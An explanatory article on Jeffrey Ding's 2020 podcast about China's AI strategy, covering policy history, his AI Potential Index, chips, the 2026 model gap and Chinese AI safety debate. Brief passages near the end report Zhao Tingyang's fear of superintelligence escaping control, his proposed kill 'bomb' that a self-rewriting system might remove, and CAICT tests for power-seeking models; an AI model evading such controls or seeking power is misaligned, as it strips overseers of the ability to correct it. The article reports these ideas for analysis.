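# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI Dream (80,000 Hours Podcast #69, 2020)

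## What is the episode about, and what did Ding say of China's AI plan?

Episode 69 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is a 97-minute recording about artificial intelligence in China. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, interviews Jeffrey Ding, who was then a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford and the lead China researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. They spoke in October 2019 at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, and Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the recording on 6 February 2020 as *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*. The interview takes up about the first 75 minutes. It also covers career advice, Huawei and the social credit system, which Ding described as a low-tech set of blacklists and credit scores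 that did not yet use machine learning. The last 20 minutes are an extract from Ding's talk at the same conference, "Re-deciphering China's AI Dream", in which he revisited a report he wrote in March 2018 and explained what he had got wrong.

Ding works mainly by translation. He told McKinsey that he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank, began translating chapters and emailed them to colleagues. The emails grew into ChinAI, a newsletter in which he has published English translations of Chinese writing on AI roughly every week since 2018. The newsletter exists because, as Ding (2019) wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Chinese outlets translate and analyse any big Western development within a day or two, while far less is translated in the other direction. His advice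 in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* is to "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing." ChinAI had reached issue 361 by June 2026, and *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from later that year, gives his current post as assistant professor of political science at George Washington University.

Ding recommended that aspiring China specialists learn Mandarin if they already know some or enjoy learning languages, since about 60 percent of his own reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin. He thought machine translation had become a workable option for everyone else, and he began each of his own translations with Google Translate. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* (2024), he shared a translator's warning that the software still turned the academic phrase "limited evidence" into a statement that evidence existed.

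### The four disputed beliefs

The 2018 report, Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, has four parts, and Ding built each around a belief that he thought common and mistaken.

- **Context:** that China's AI planning began with a state plan in 2017. Ding replied that cities and companies already had plans, and that much of the 2017 document came from older science policy.
- **Components:** that China's approach is top-down and monolithic. Ding saw ministries, firms, laboratories and local governments each pursuing their own interests.
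- **Capabilities:** that China is winning an AI arms race. His AI Potential Index, a rough score for a country's share of the world's AI capability, put China at about half the American level.
- **Consequences:** that people in China hardly discuss AI ethics and safety. Ding pointed to the Tencent book, among other writings.

### The 2017 plan and its precursors

The plan is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. It drew attention abroad at once, with DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) coming out on 1 August. The plan sets goals for three dates, each with figures for gross output, which is an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries.

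| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion (USD 22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | RMB 400 billion (USD 60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion (USD 150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion |

These targets were steep. The market research firm iiMedia put the industry's output at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about 15 billion for 2017, so the 2020 target implied tenfold growth in three years. The targets were also loose, because the line between "core" and "related" is unclear and officials who want to report success have some room to choose what they count. The best definition Ding could find, in an earlier government plan, counts deep learning, chips, sensors and computer vision as core technologies,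 but not smart vehicles, wearable devices or robots.

Ding starts his account of China's AI policy in 2006, earlier than the AI plan that many foreign readers took as its beginning. In February of that year, the State Council issued a fifteen-year plan for science and technology, with an estimated RMB 500 billion in funding and sixteen "megaprojects", large state programmes in fields such as integrated circuits and nuclear reactors. The plan made "indigenous innovation" an explicit aim, which later documents on AI repeat. In 2015, China launched Internet Plus, a campaign to spread internet technology through the rest of the economy. Four agencies added an AI plan to the campaign in 2016, with the goal of a market worth hundreds of billions of RMB. *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security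 and Emerging Technology (CSET), refers directly to the State Council's guidance on Internet Plus in its opening lines.

By February 2017 the government had added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to a list of fifteen megaprojects it had announced seven months earlier. Some of the scholars Ding cites regard megaprojects as existing programmes under a new name. A month before the State Council issued its AI plan, the city of Tianjin announced a USD 5 billion fund for its own AI industry.

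Chinese writers of the period did not think their country led in AI. The Obama White House published three reports on AI, the first in October 2016. Ding notes that Chinese searches for the term jumped when that report appeared, and that some analysts found echoes of the reports in the State Council plan. The Tencent book called the United States the undoubted forerunner and Japan a "robot superpower". New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* quotes the Wuzhen Institute, a government-connected think tank, as saying that China trailed the United States on most AI indicators. Chinese strategists therefore believed they were responding to an American strategy, even as American commentators called for a national strategy to catch up with China.

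It is harder to say how much the White House reports influenced the Chinese government. The largest spike in Chinese searches for AI in 2016 came after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and two professors who advised on the plan called that match a "Sputnik moment". In a footnote, Ding warns of "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that another government interprets events as one's own would.

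Ding is plainly right about the date. But most of the precursors he lists are central government documents, so they show that central planning for AI began before 2017 without showing that the central government wasn't leading. In the interview he went further and said that the central government was following companies and local governments. The evidence for this is mixed. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the national plan, but also that the plan prompted more than 20 provinces to issue at least 30 policies by the end of 2018.

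### Who is in charge

Ding called the error of treating China as one actor the "China abstraction problem", and made a similar complaint about the word "AI". In his own writing he tries to name the party leadership, a particular city, a company or a think tank, so that one person's words are not taken to represent a billion people. He admitted that the title of his own report treats China as one actor, but said that nobody would read it otherwise.

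Ding's evidence counts more against the belief that China's AI plan is "monolithic" than against the belief that it is "top-down". The 2016 plan under Internet Plus assigned the advancement of AI to four bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; the Ministry of Science and Technology; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. A year later, the State Council plan called for an implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. An American researcher whom Ding cites interpreted this as the science ministry asserting itself against its rivals. In December 2017 the industry ministry published its own three-year action plan. The release notice, translated by Triolo and Kania in *Translation*, presents the document as a way of implementing the State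 Council plan. The ministry was following the central government while reserving a share of the work for itself. Fifteen agencies eventually took part in the implementation office.

There was precedent for this in the 2006 science plan. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft it, and scientists and bureaucrats quarrelled so sharply that a group of prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. All this is strong evidence that Chinese policymaking is not monolithic, but weaker evidence against top-down direction, since the ministries were competing for a mandate that only the State Council could grant.

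The provinces, which control much of the money, raise the same difficulty. Provincial and local governments accounted for 59 percent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48 percent in 2007–2011. When Nesta added up the local AI plans that give figures, the total was a core industry of RMB 429 billion by 2020, nearly three times the national target of RMB 150 billion. This could mean that local ambitions exceeded the central government's, or that local officials were trying to please it. Nesta quotes an analysis of an earlier industrial campaign, Made in China 2025, in which local authorities inflated the size of their funds "in order to signal compliance with central government policies." Some of the AI targets were not feasible. Sichuan's was twice that of the city of Beijing, which had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Tianjin's fund, which Nesta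 puts at USD 15 billion, three times the sum in Ding's report, turned out not to be an actual outlay of money. The local plans are good evidence that many actors are involved, but the sums attached to them are unreliable.

Ding's case is strongest on the role of companies. Asked who leads AI research in China, he said "very much private companies" and named Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Science and Technology of China as the main laboratories close to the state. His report contrasts AI with biotechnology, an earlier priority for which the state had used similar programmes, key laboratories and talent schemes. BGI, China's leading genomics company, raised USD 81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised. The Chinese government had never before tried to steer a strategic technology whose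 main developers were so large and so exposed to foreign markets.

Ding's favourite example of divided interests is a vote on 5G, the mobile phone standard. In 2016, when the industry body 3GPP was choosing methods for correcting errors in transmitted data, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo voted for a method backed by the American firm Qualcomm over one backed by Huawei. When the vote became widely known in China two years later, Ding said, Lenovo had to apologise publicly and deny that it had voted against Huawei.

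According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei voted to use its own method, Polar code, by itself in the first round, while most Chinese manufacturers wanted to combine it with the competing method. Lenovo did vote for Polar code in the November 2016 vote on a different channel, and Polar code won. China Daily reports that Huawei confirmed this. The supposed apology was a letter in which Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, called on employees to defend the company's honour. Lenovo said it first voted in line with its existing technology and patents, and later with the development of the whole Chinese industry in mind.

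The first vote supports Ding's view, since a Chinese firm voted in line with its patent interests. What happened next counts against it, because a social media backlash led Lenovo, one of the country's best-known companies, to insist on its loyalty. Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* quotes Liu's statement that Chinese companies "should be united and not torn apart by outsiders."

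Ding's report also contains much evidence against his own thesis. More than 35 technology companies, including Baidu, had set up internal Communist Party committees, which check that the business serves the party's objectives. Regulators were discussing "special management shares", 1 percent stakes that would come with a board seat and the right to monitor content on a company's platforms. The science ministry had chosen Baidu to lead the national AI platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba the one for smart cities, Tencent the one for medical imaging and iFlyTek the one for voice technology.

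Local governments and state-owned companies also set up government guidance funds to invest in favoured industries. These funds had put more than USD 1 billion into domestic startups, and for 2016 they aimed to raise RMB 3.3 trillion, against 2.2 trillion raised by private funds. Their record was weak, as none of the 911 funds had yet successfully sold out of an investment. Ding reconciles all this with his argument by saying that the central government sends broad signals and the other actors respond in their own interest. That is a fair description of 2018, but it depends on the central government choosing not to use the levers it was then putting in place.

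### The state's hand since the episode

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The first, when the state spent heavily and regulated little, ended in early 2020, just as the episode came out. In the crackdown that followed, regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing, fined Alibaba USD 2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi. State bodies also took board seats in some technology firms. The Cyberspace Administration took over the lead in AI policy from the science ministry and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, mainly to control information.

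The government loosened its control again after November 2022. Chinese leaders had seen from ChatGPT that their companies were behind, and economic growth for the year had dropped to 3.1 percent. The events that followed are some of the best evidence for Ding's account. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in print, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The National Development and Reform Commission signed it second, a sign of its rising influence in a system where the order of signatures affects budgets and careers.

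Singer and Sheehan attribute these swings to the leadership's confidence. The leadership tightens control when it thinks Chinese technology is strong and the economy can bear the cost, and relaxes control when it feels behind. These two conditions have diverged since early 2025, with the startup DeepSeek releasing a model at the global frontier while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan list the lead agency for this period as still to be determined.

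Industrial policy has repeated the pattern of 2017. The AI Plus initiative, a drive to put AI into every sector, began in 2024 as little more than a slogan, and local governments turned it into their own targets. Liaoning province, for example, promised an RMB 100 billion AI industry by 2027. The central government has since made the initiative more concrete. According to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. In *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, Kong and Li (2026) find that the recommendations for the next five-year plan formalise the initiative and treat AI as a central driver of national modernisation, whereas earlier policy treated it as a support for the digital economy.

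The state has been much more direct with DeepSeek, the most successful company. Officials in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they can meet its managers and have told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and was not part of any national plan, much as one would expect from Ding's account, and the controls came after it had succeeded. Singer and Sheehan expect more such controls if the economy recovers.

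## Was Chinese AI overrated in 2020, and how far behind is it now?

Ding's AI Potential Index, from 2018, gave China a score of 17 and the United States 33, where 100 would mean that one country controlled the technology completely. The index was his answer to people who thought that China was winning in AI, who usually cited a large total such as its number of patents, papers or internet users.

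### How the index works

The index has four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. Ding couldn't measure any of them directly, so he used proxy statistics, each expressed as a country's percentage of the world total.

| Driver | Proxy | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| | Funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
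| | **Average** | **5.8** | **46.2** |
| Data | **Mobile users, 2016** | **20.0** | **5.5** |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
| | **Average** | **16.8** | **37.3** |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| | Equity funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |
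| | **Average** | **25.9** | **41.1** |

The average of the four driver scores is 17.1 for China and 32.5 for the United States, which Ding rounded to 17 and 33.

China led only on data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile users. He had estimates of China's share of the world's data, including one of 20 percent by 2020, but he could find no comparable American figure. The American count of 416.7 million mobile users is larger than the country's population because it comes from World Bank data on subscriptions.

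Some people thought that the lead in data would outweigh everything else, and Ding used the index to test how important data would have to be for that to happen. He multiplied the data score by an unknown number x, divided the other three scores by x, and set the two countries' totals equal:

20x + (5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9)/x = 5.5x + (46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1)/x

The sums in brackets are 48.5 and 124.6, so the equation reduces to 14.5x = 76.1/x, which makes x² about 5.25 and x about 2.29. Since the test multiplies data by x and divides everything else by x, data would have to weigh about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level. Ding's report gives "over four times", which is true but understates the ratio because he rounded x down to 2 before calculating it.

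The index's proxies are less reliable than its arithmetic. The commercial score averages China's 6.6 percent share of investment over five years with its 48 percent share of start-up funding in 2017 alone. China's share of that funding was only 11.3 percent in 2016. The index would be 14 for China and 33 for the United States without the 2017 funding figure, or 20 and 32 without the older investment figure. China's score is therefore between 44 and 61 percent of the American score, depending on which years count. "About half" is a fair summary, but the index is too imprecise for a more exact estimate.

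Half of the hardware score depends on money raised by four makers of FPGAs, two in each country. Ding wrote in the same report that graphics processors (GPUs) were the best chips for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialised in GPUs and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did, so a measure based on GPUs would probably have put China further behind.

### Why Ding dropped the index

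Ding said on the podcast that his colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI had debated whether to release the index at all. In the talk at the end of the episode, he called it "not a good approximation". He mainly regretted using the number of mobile users in a country as the proxy for data, because that number has no meaningful effect on which country gets a head start in self-driving cars. The episode's written introduction still presents the index as an imperfect measure that dispels the idea that China leads in AI.

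Ding withdrew the number but kept the conclusion. In July 2019 he told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that China's strength in AI was exaggerated, partly because reports seldom compared it with other countries. China had more AI patents and papers, but researchers outside China cited American ones more often. Its database of more than a billion facial images was not unique, since the FBI had access to over 640 million. Estimates of its AI workforce could include people with only technical certificates.

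Ding said in the talk that the index's deeper fault was treating AI as one thing. He called this the "tech abstraction problem" and gave another example from the US Department of Commerce, which had proposed export controls on 14 categories of emerging technology, including AI. The AI category ranged from branches of mathematics to specific hardware, while robotics and advanced surveillance, which increasingly use AI, had their own categories.

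Ding's remedy was to divide AI by depth and width. Depth refers to the layers of the AI value chain, from basic software, through algorithms that companies license to each other, to finished products such as smart speakers. Width refers to subfields. He said a claim that China leads in language processing means little until one knows whether the language is Chinese or English.

He had already tried this in June 2019, in written testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. There he compared inputs with outputs, one layer of the value chain with another, and one subfield with another. The results varied enormously:

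- **Open-source AI software:** American developers accounted for 66 percent and Chinese developers for 13 percent.
- **AI experts, narrowly defined:** the United States had 41 percent and China 2 percent.
- **Facial-recognition patents:** China had about 900 and the United States fewer than 150.

The expert counts show how much the old index depended on definitions. In 2018 Ding counted two American experts for every Chinese one, but by the narrow definition the ratio was about twenty to one. The patents favor China, though the objection about quality that Ding raised with Vanian also applies to them.

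This method is better than the index, but it lets anyone who wants to show that China is ahead, or hopelessly behind, choose the layer that suits them. Ding said the bottom layer matters because programmers get used to a company's framework, which makes them easier to recruit, and because outside developers improve the framework for free. He did not explain how to weigh a lead there against a lead in products.

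### Does China have an advantage in data?

The strongest advocates of the data argument worked in the industry. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, told Y Combinator (2017) that data was becoming "a primary means of production", as land had been in the age of farming. He said a company could hire a million great engineers and still fail to build a system that understood conversation if it had no training data. China's social and economic policy made some kinds of data much easier to acquire, which gave the country a structural advantage.

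Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent. Each user also produced three to four times as much data, because people in China paid, travelled and ordered food by phone. Together, this gave the Chinese company roughly ten times the data. Lee argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, as Fortune (2018) summarised it, that AI had moved from an "Age of Discovery" to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with a lot of data would beat brilliant researchers. According to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, he thought China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years.

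Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, thought all this was vastly overstated. Wiblin recalled joking with her in an earlier episode that if data from Chinese phones was so valuable, the People's Liberation Army would be able to make Americans excellent product recommendations. The point was that data collected for one purpose is often useless for another. While Ding was writing his report, Toner had also pointed out to him that future systems might need less ready-made data, since robots, for instance, could train in simulations.

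Ding agreed that people overstated China's data advantage, and suggested that they were confusing political control with economic growth. Having a lot of data may help an authoritarian government control its population, but it won't necessarily make the economy grow faster. He doubted that better facial recognition would have much economic effect. He had also noted in his report that China's closed internet kept foreign companies away from Chinese data, but left Chinese companies out of any pooling of data across borders.

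Events have favoured Ding and Toner. Lee openly assumed that no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning was coming soon, though he said this might well be wrong. If one did come, he expected the United States to lead. Large language models were that breakthrough, and American companies led it. The models learned mainly from text and computer code, much of it on the open web, so records of bicycle rentals and takeaway orders were little help. Lee's forecast about business applications is harder to judge, because it was about who would make money from the technology, and he accepted at the time that Chinese technology was "substantially behind".

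Lu was more accurate about research than about data. He expected Chinese institutions to produce groundbreaking work on the level of OpenAI's or DeepMind's within five to ten years, or between 2022 and 2027.

### Chips and compute

Hardware was China's lowest score in the index, and Ding was pessimistic about it in his report. Domestic production met less than 13 percent of China's demand for integrated circuits. He wrote that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all." The one encouraging sign was supercomputers. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest, and the United States had 168. But these were general-purpose machines, and the report quoted a physicist who warned that they might matter less if other countries built new ones specifically for AI.

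Wiblin asked how a country so good at manufacturing had fallen behind in chips. Ding replied that China had been trying to catch up for about 40 years, and gave several reasons why it had failed. The Cultural Revolution had taken a generation of scientists and technicians out of their laboratories, including those who would have trained the next generation. Chipmakers also learn by doing, so the company that leads in one generation of chips has an advantage in the next. That favoured TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. New plants cost billions and take years to pay off, so policy mistakes are expensive.

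Ding called compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, "a very salient lever of influence", but left open whether a country with enough money could buy all it wanted. The US government began using that influence in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has since tightened some of the rules and relaxed others. The restrictions also partly settled Ding's question about money. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been funding.

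Ding also guessed that progress in chips might slow down enough for China to catch up. Chipmakers name each generation by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer chips, and he wondered whether 7 nanometres was much better than 15. By 2023 the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones, but TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018 and was already making 3-nanometre ones. In the interview, Wiblin described China reaching the level of five or ten years ago and finding that the leaders had moved on, and so far that has been the better forecast.

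### The gap in 2026

Chinese companies have caught up much more in models than in chips, mostly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models used to be Western. On a SemiAnalysis scale where the best result of each era is 100, Llama 2, from the American company Meta, scored 39.9 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5.

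The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI has since taken the lead. Its Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so independent tests of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are more informative. Willison (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

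How many months this amounts to depends on the test:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) | Artificial Analysis scores, against the best public closed models | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

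*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis, helps explain the spread. It used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shortest estimates probably understate the lag. They also leave out the stronger models that American companies have built but not released. Even so, a gap of under a year is small, and smaller than Ding's work would have led most readers to expect.

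Ding's 2019 figures for open-source software aren't comparable with these models, because he was counting frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, the tools programmers use to build models. PyTorch came from Meta and TensorFlow from Google, and a Chinese lead in open-weight models does not by itself change who makes the frameworks. Raschka's figures do show such a lead. Kimi was about three months behind the closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

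A lead in open-weight models also doesn't mean a lead in revenue, because other companies can run a downloaded model without buying access from its developer. Ding wrote in 2018 that judging China's AI sector would take firmer figures than investment, such as revenues. Anthropic's revenue alone was USD 17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) argues that American companies may struggle to charge a premium if businesses can get most of what they need from cheaper models they control. Moonshot is no longer especially cheap, though. Willison lists its K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

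Ding was right in 2020 that Chinese AI was overrated, and the alarm in Beijing over ChatGPT almost three years later is good evidence of that. His index estimated a country's share of the world's resources for AI, whereas a lag in months compares the best models, so the small gap in 2026 does not refute the index. A country with half the resources can stay close behind a leader by learning quickly from its work. Ding noted in his report that Chinese researchers could rapidly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world.

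In hindsight, the weakest part of Ding's assessment is his judgement that Chinese AI companies lacked fundamental innovation. Moonshot, for example, now develops its own methods. In its experiments, a new way of passing information between a model's layers matched the standard design with 20 percent less training compute, which is useful for a company that cannot freely buy the best chips.

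## Is AI safety discussed in China?

Ding easily showed that people in China were already discussing AI safety when he wrote his report. He attributed the belief that they weren't partly to language, since few foreigners read Chinese writing on AI. It is harder to tell whether this writing changed anything in the laboratories.

### What the Chinese writers argued

Ding's main evidence was the Tencent book that had started him translating, published in November 2017. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, helped write it. One chapter goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines from a conference in California that January, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Another chapter is about national advantage. In Ding's translation, it says that leadership on ethics and safety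 would help China seize the strategic high ground and go from follower to leader in AI legislation. The book shows that a large company and a state think tank knew the Western debate well, but also saw safety partly as a field in which to compete.

CAICT launched the book at a seminar where the speakers disagreed. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, thought people should embrace AI and not worry about it too much. Li Guobin, who ran a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to deal with AI's legal problems before they arose. Ding noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed regulation and philosophising altogether.

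The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went much further than the book. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, shared a translation of his long essay and compared him with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* popularised the subject in the West. Zhao had four near-term worries: the choices a self-driving car must make, unemployment, the weakening of ties between people, and AI weapons. In the long run he thought superintelligence could threaten human existence, and he proposed conditions for making it safe:

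- Energy must be so plentiful that humans and machines don't compete for it.
- Designers must build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system trying to change its own programming.
- The world needs a new political order, which Zhao calls *Tianxia*, or "all under heaven", after an idea from imperial China.

Ding told Wiblin that he did not completely understand *Tianxia*. He took it to mean a world government that could solve shared problems, though not one run by China. Of the three conditions, a laboratory could build only the bomb, and a system able to rewrite itself might be able to remove it. Zhao does not seem to have become more confident since. In an endorsement published by Fudan University (2026) for a book on superintelligence, he warns that all the proposed responses have shortcomings and may not work.

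Zhou Zhihua, who heads a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University, argued in the journal of the China Computer Federation that researchers should not work on strong AI under any circumstances. This is stricter than the Asilomar Principles, which set conditions for building superintelligence but don't rule it out. His view was probably in the minority. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports a survey in which most respondents thought strong AI should be developed. The 1,032 valid responses came mainly from young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI.

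Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain who leads a group on AI and international security at Tsinghua, was more interested in how AI would affect relations between states. In an essay that Ding translated with Brian Tse, she suggested that AI could unite China, the United States, Russia and everyone else as an invasion from Mars would. The comparison has a weakness, because AI, unlike an invasion, could give one country an advantage over the others.

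Fu Ying told a forum near Beijing in November 2019 that superintelligence was still very distant (Fu 2020, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*). She said the pressing question was whether China and the United States would cooperate or use technology to weaken each other. She pointed out that the Americans and Soviets had agreed to restrain themselves only after several crises, and asked whether the world needed a bigger one this time. In February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she told an audience in Paris that China paid close attention to the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that few people saw much promise in cooperation with the United States.

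### Few Chinese names on Western lists

Ding's own report contains the best evidence against him, in a set of figures that he credits to Tse.

| Group | Total | At Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees at the Asilomar conference, 2017 | More than 150 | 1 |
| Researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme | 37 | 0 |
| Publications funded by the same programme | 45 | 0 |
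| AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's letter against autonomous weapons | 3,462 | 3 |

The one attendee was Andrew Ng, who then worked at Baidu but had left by the time Ding wrote. All three signatories were at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, so none were from the mainland. In Ding's index, China had 13 percent of the world's AI experts. If they had signed at the same rate as everyone else, the letter would have had about 450 signatures from China. Even with his stricter 2019 estimate of 2 percent, it would have had about 70.

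All these figures concern the activities of one American nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the Asilomar conference. As Ding argued, they show that Chinese researchers had little contact with the Western safety community, but they do not measure what those researchers discussed at home. Ding also conceded to Wiblin that the Chinese debate was less mature than the one in Britain, the United States and Europe. His list of writers supports this, since it includes a philosopher, a diplomat and a policy book but only one person who ran an AI laboratory, Zhou.

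### What nobody could discuss

Some subjects were off limits. Ding said that Chinese writers did not discuss the ethics of using facial recognition disproportionately against ethnic minorities. He cited reporting by Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* on systems that count the faces they classify as those of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. The systems set off an alarm if the count in a neighbourhood passes a threshold within a set time. Police were using them in Xinjiang and in other provinces.

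People in China could discuss privacy, but mostly when the threat was a company leaking someone's bank records. Wiblin asked whether Westerners had a double standard, given what the US National Security Agency does. Ding largely agreed that the technical capabilities might be similar, but said American whistleblowers and campaigners could push back, while China had little similar pushback beyond a few think tanks working on personal data.

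This seriously limits Ding's claim, because censorship kept people from discussing the case in which AI was already doing the most harm, while leaving them free to discuss superintelligence, which did not exist. The facial-recognition company Megvii is a good example. Ding told KAS, a German political foundation, that Megvii had published AI principles and planned an ethics board with outside members. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to surveil Uyghurs. Ding said in the same interview that many such principles, in China and elsewhere, were aspirational, and that the hard part was finding out which ones were actually enforced.

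Ding changed his account of the social credit system. His 2018 report described a planned system that would constantly monitor every citizen and rank each one's trustworthiness. The score would affect mortgages, jobs and the schools a person's children could attend. But he added that only local pilots were running and that new privacy rules might prevent some of the schemes. By the time of the episode he described the system as low-tech, citing Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who thought Western observers were projecting their worst fears onto China.

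Later research supports the second account. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system for the Berlin think tank MERICS, found a patchwork of regulatory records and blacklists, many of them about companies, and no national score for individuals. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, gave residents points. The surveillance in Xinjiang was real and separate from the social credit system, so people who dismissed the social credit story as a myth could easily worry too little about other surveillance in China.

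### Testing for *anquan*

China has since set up many rules and institutions for AI safety, but the word "safety" can mislead English readers because Chinese uses one term, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The term can cover models escaping human control, hackers breaking into models, or models producing politically forbidden text. CSET's English translation of China's standard for generative AI uses "cybersecurity risks" and "safety baselines" in the same sentence. ChinAI uses "safety/security" to cover both meanings.

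CAICT, the think tank behind the 2017 book, now runs the most active safety tests. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with an industry alliance, which helps persuade companies to take part. The first version tested whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity, along with more ordinary faults. A year later, Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that only CAICT published new results every quarter. The other two had hardly changed since their launch. The SuperCLUE group had last added models to its benchmark in January 2024, and the benchmark from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had stopped in December 2023.

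Ding also thought CAICT's tests were shrinking, because its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. He corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, saying he had missed a detailed round of tests on models that write code. In July 2025, CAICT had graded 15 of these models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

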